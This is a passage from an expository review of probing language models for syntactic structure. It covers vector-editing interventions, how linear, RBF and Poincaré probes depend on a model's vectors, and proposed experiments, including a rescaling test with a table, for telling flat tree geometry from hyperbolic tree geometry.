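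*Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* reverses the experiment by editing a vector and observing the probe. It compares "What did she think he ate?" with "What did she expect him to eat?". In both questions, the embedded subject ("he" or "him") is one arc from its verb and two arcs from "what". But in all 13 models, the linear probe places the subject and verb closer together in the first question than in the second.

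The researchers then replaced the vector for "expect" with the vector for a verb like "think", without changing the text. This should move the subject closer to its verb and further from "what", and the reverse exchange should do the opposite. All the shifts went in the predicted direction in 8 of the 13 models. The result shows that information about the main verb affects the distances that the linear probe measures later in the sentence. The study doesn't establish whether those distances affect what the model writes.

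Only two experiments come close to testing a variant's own geometry. Limisiewicz removed an orthogonal probe's axes from BERT-large, and Diego-Simón and colleagues added and subtracted the Polar Probe's prototypes in Llama. Neither experiment involved dependency trees, since the first dealt with gender and the second with relations between described entities.

However, removing a probe's directions can't establish which geometry is right. The linear, RBF and Poincaré probes all depend on a word's vector only through its product with a matrix. If an edit removed everything in the vectors that affects this product, the matrix would map all words to the same point, and all three probes would predict distances of zero. If the model then performed worse, that would show that it depends on that part of its vectors, but not whether the geometry there is flat or curved.

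A better test would use an edit for which the geometries predict different trees. Suppose an experimenter halved the part of every vector that the matrix reads. The linear probe's squared distances would all shrink to a quarter, so its tree would stay the same. In the Poincaré ball, the order of the distances can change. Halving the tangent vectors in the earlier Poincaré example shows this. The first pair has lengths of 1 and 3 in the same direction, and the second pair is perpendicular, with lengths of 1.2:

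| Scale | First pair, flat | Second pair, flat | First pair, hyperbolic | Second pair, hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.00 | 1.70 | 4.00 | 4.12 |
| Halved | 1.00 | 0.85 | 2.00 | 1.86 |

The second pair is always closer in flat space, but in the ball it is closer only after halving. If a model's grammatical choices changed in line with the new hyperbolic tree, that would support curvature in a way that no UUAS score can. Rescaling could also disturb the model in other ways, so the experiment would need a control that changes other directions by the same amount.

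An experimenter could test the Polar Probe by exchanging the subject and object components of "dog" and "cat" in "The dog chased a cat" and then asking the model which animal did the chasing. If the answer switched from "dog" to "cat", and random changes of the same size didn't cause the same switch, that would show that the model uses these directions. It wouldn't show that the model encodes the relation as an angle between the noun and its verb, because the model would give the same answer if it marked each noun with its role.
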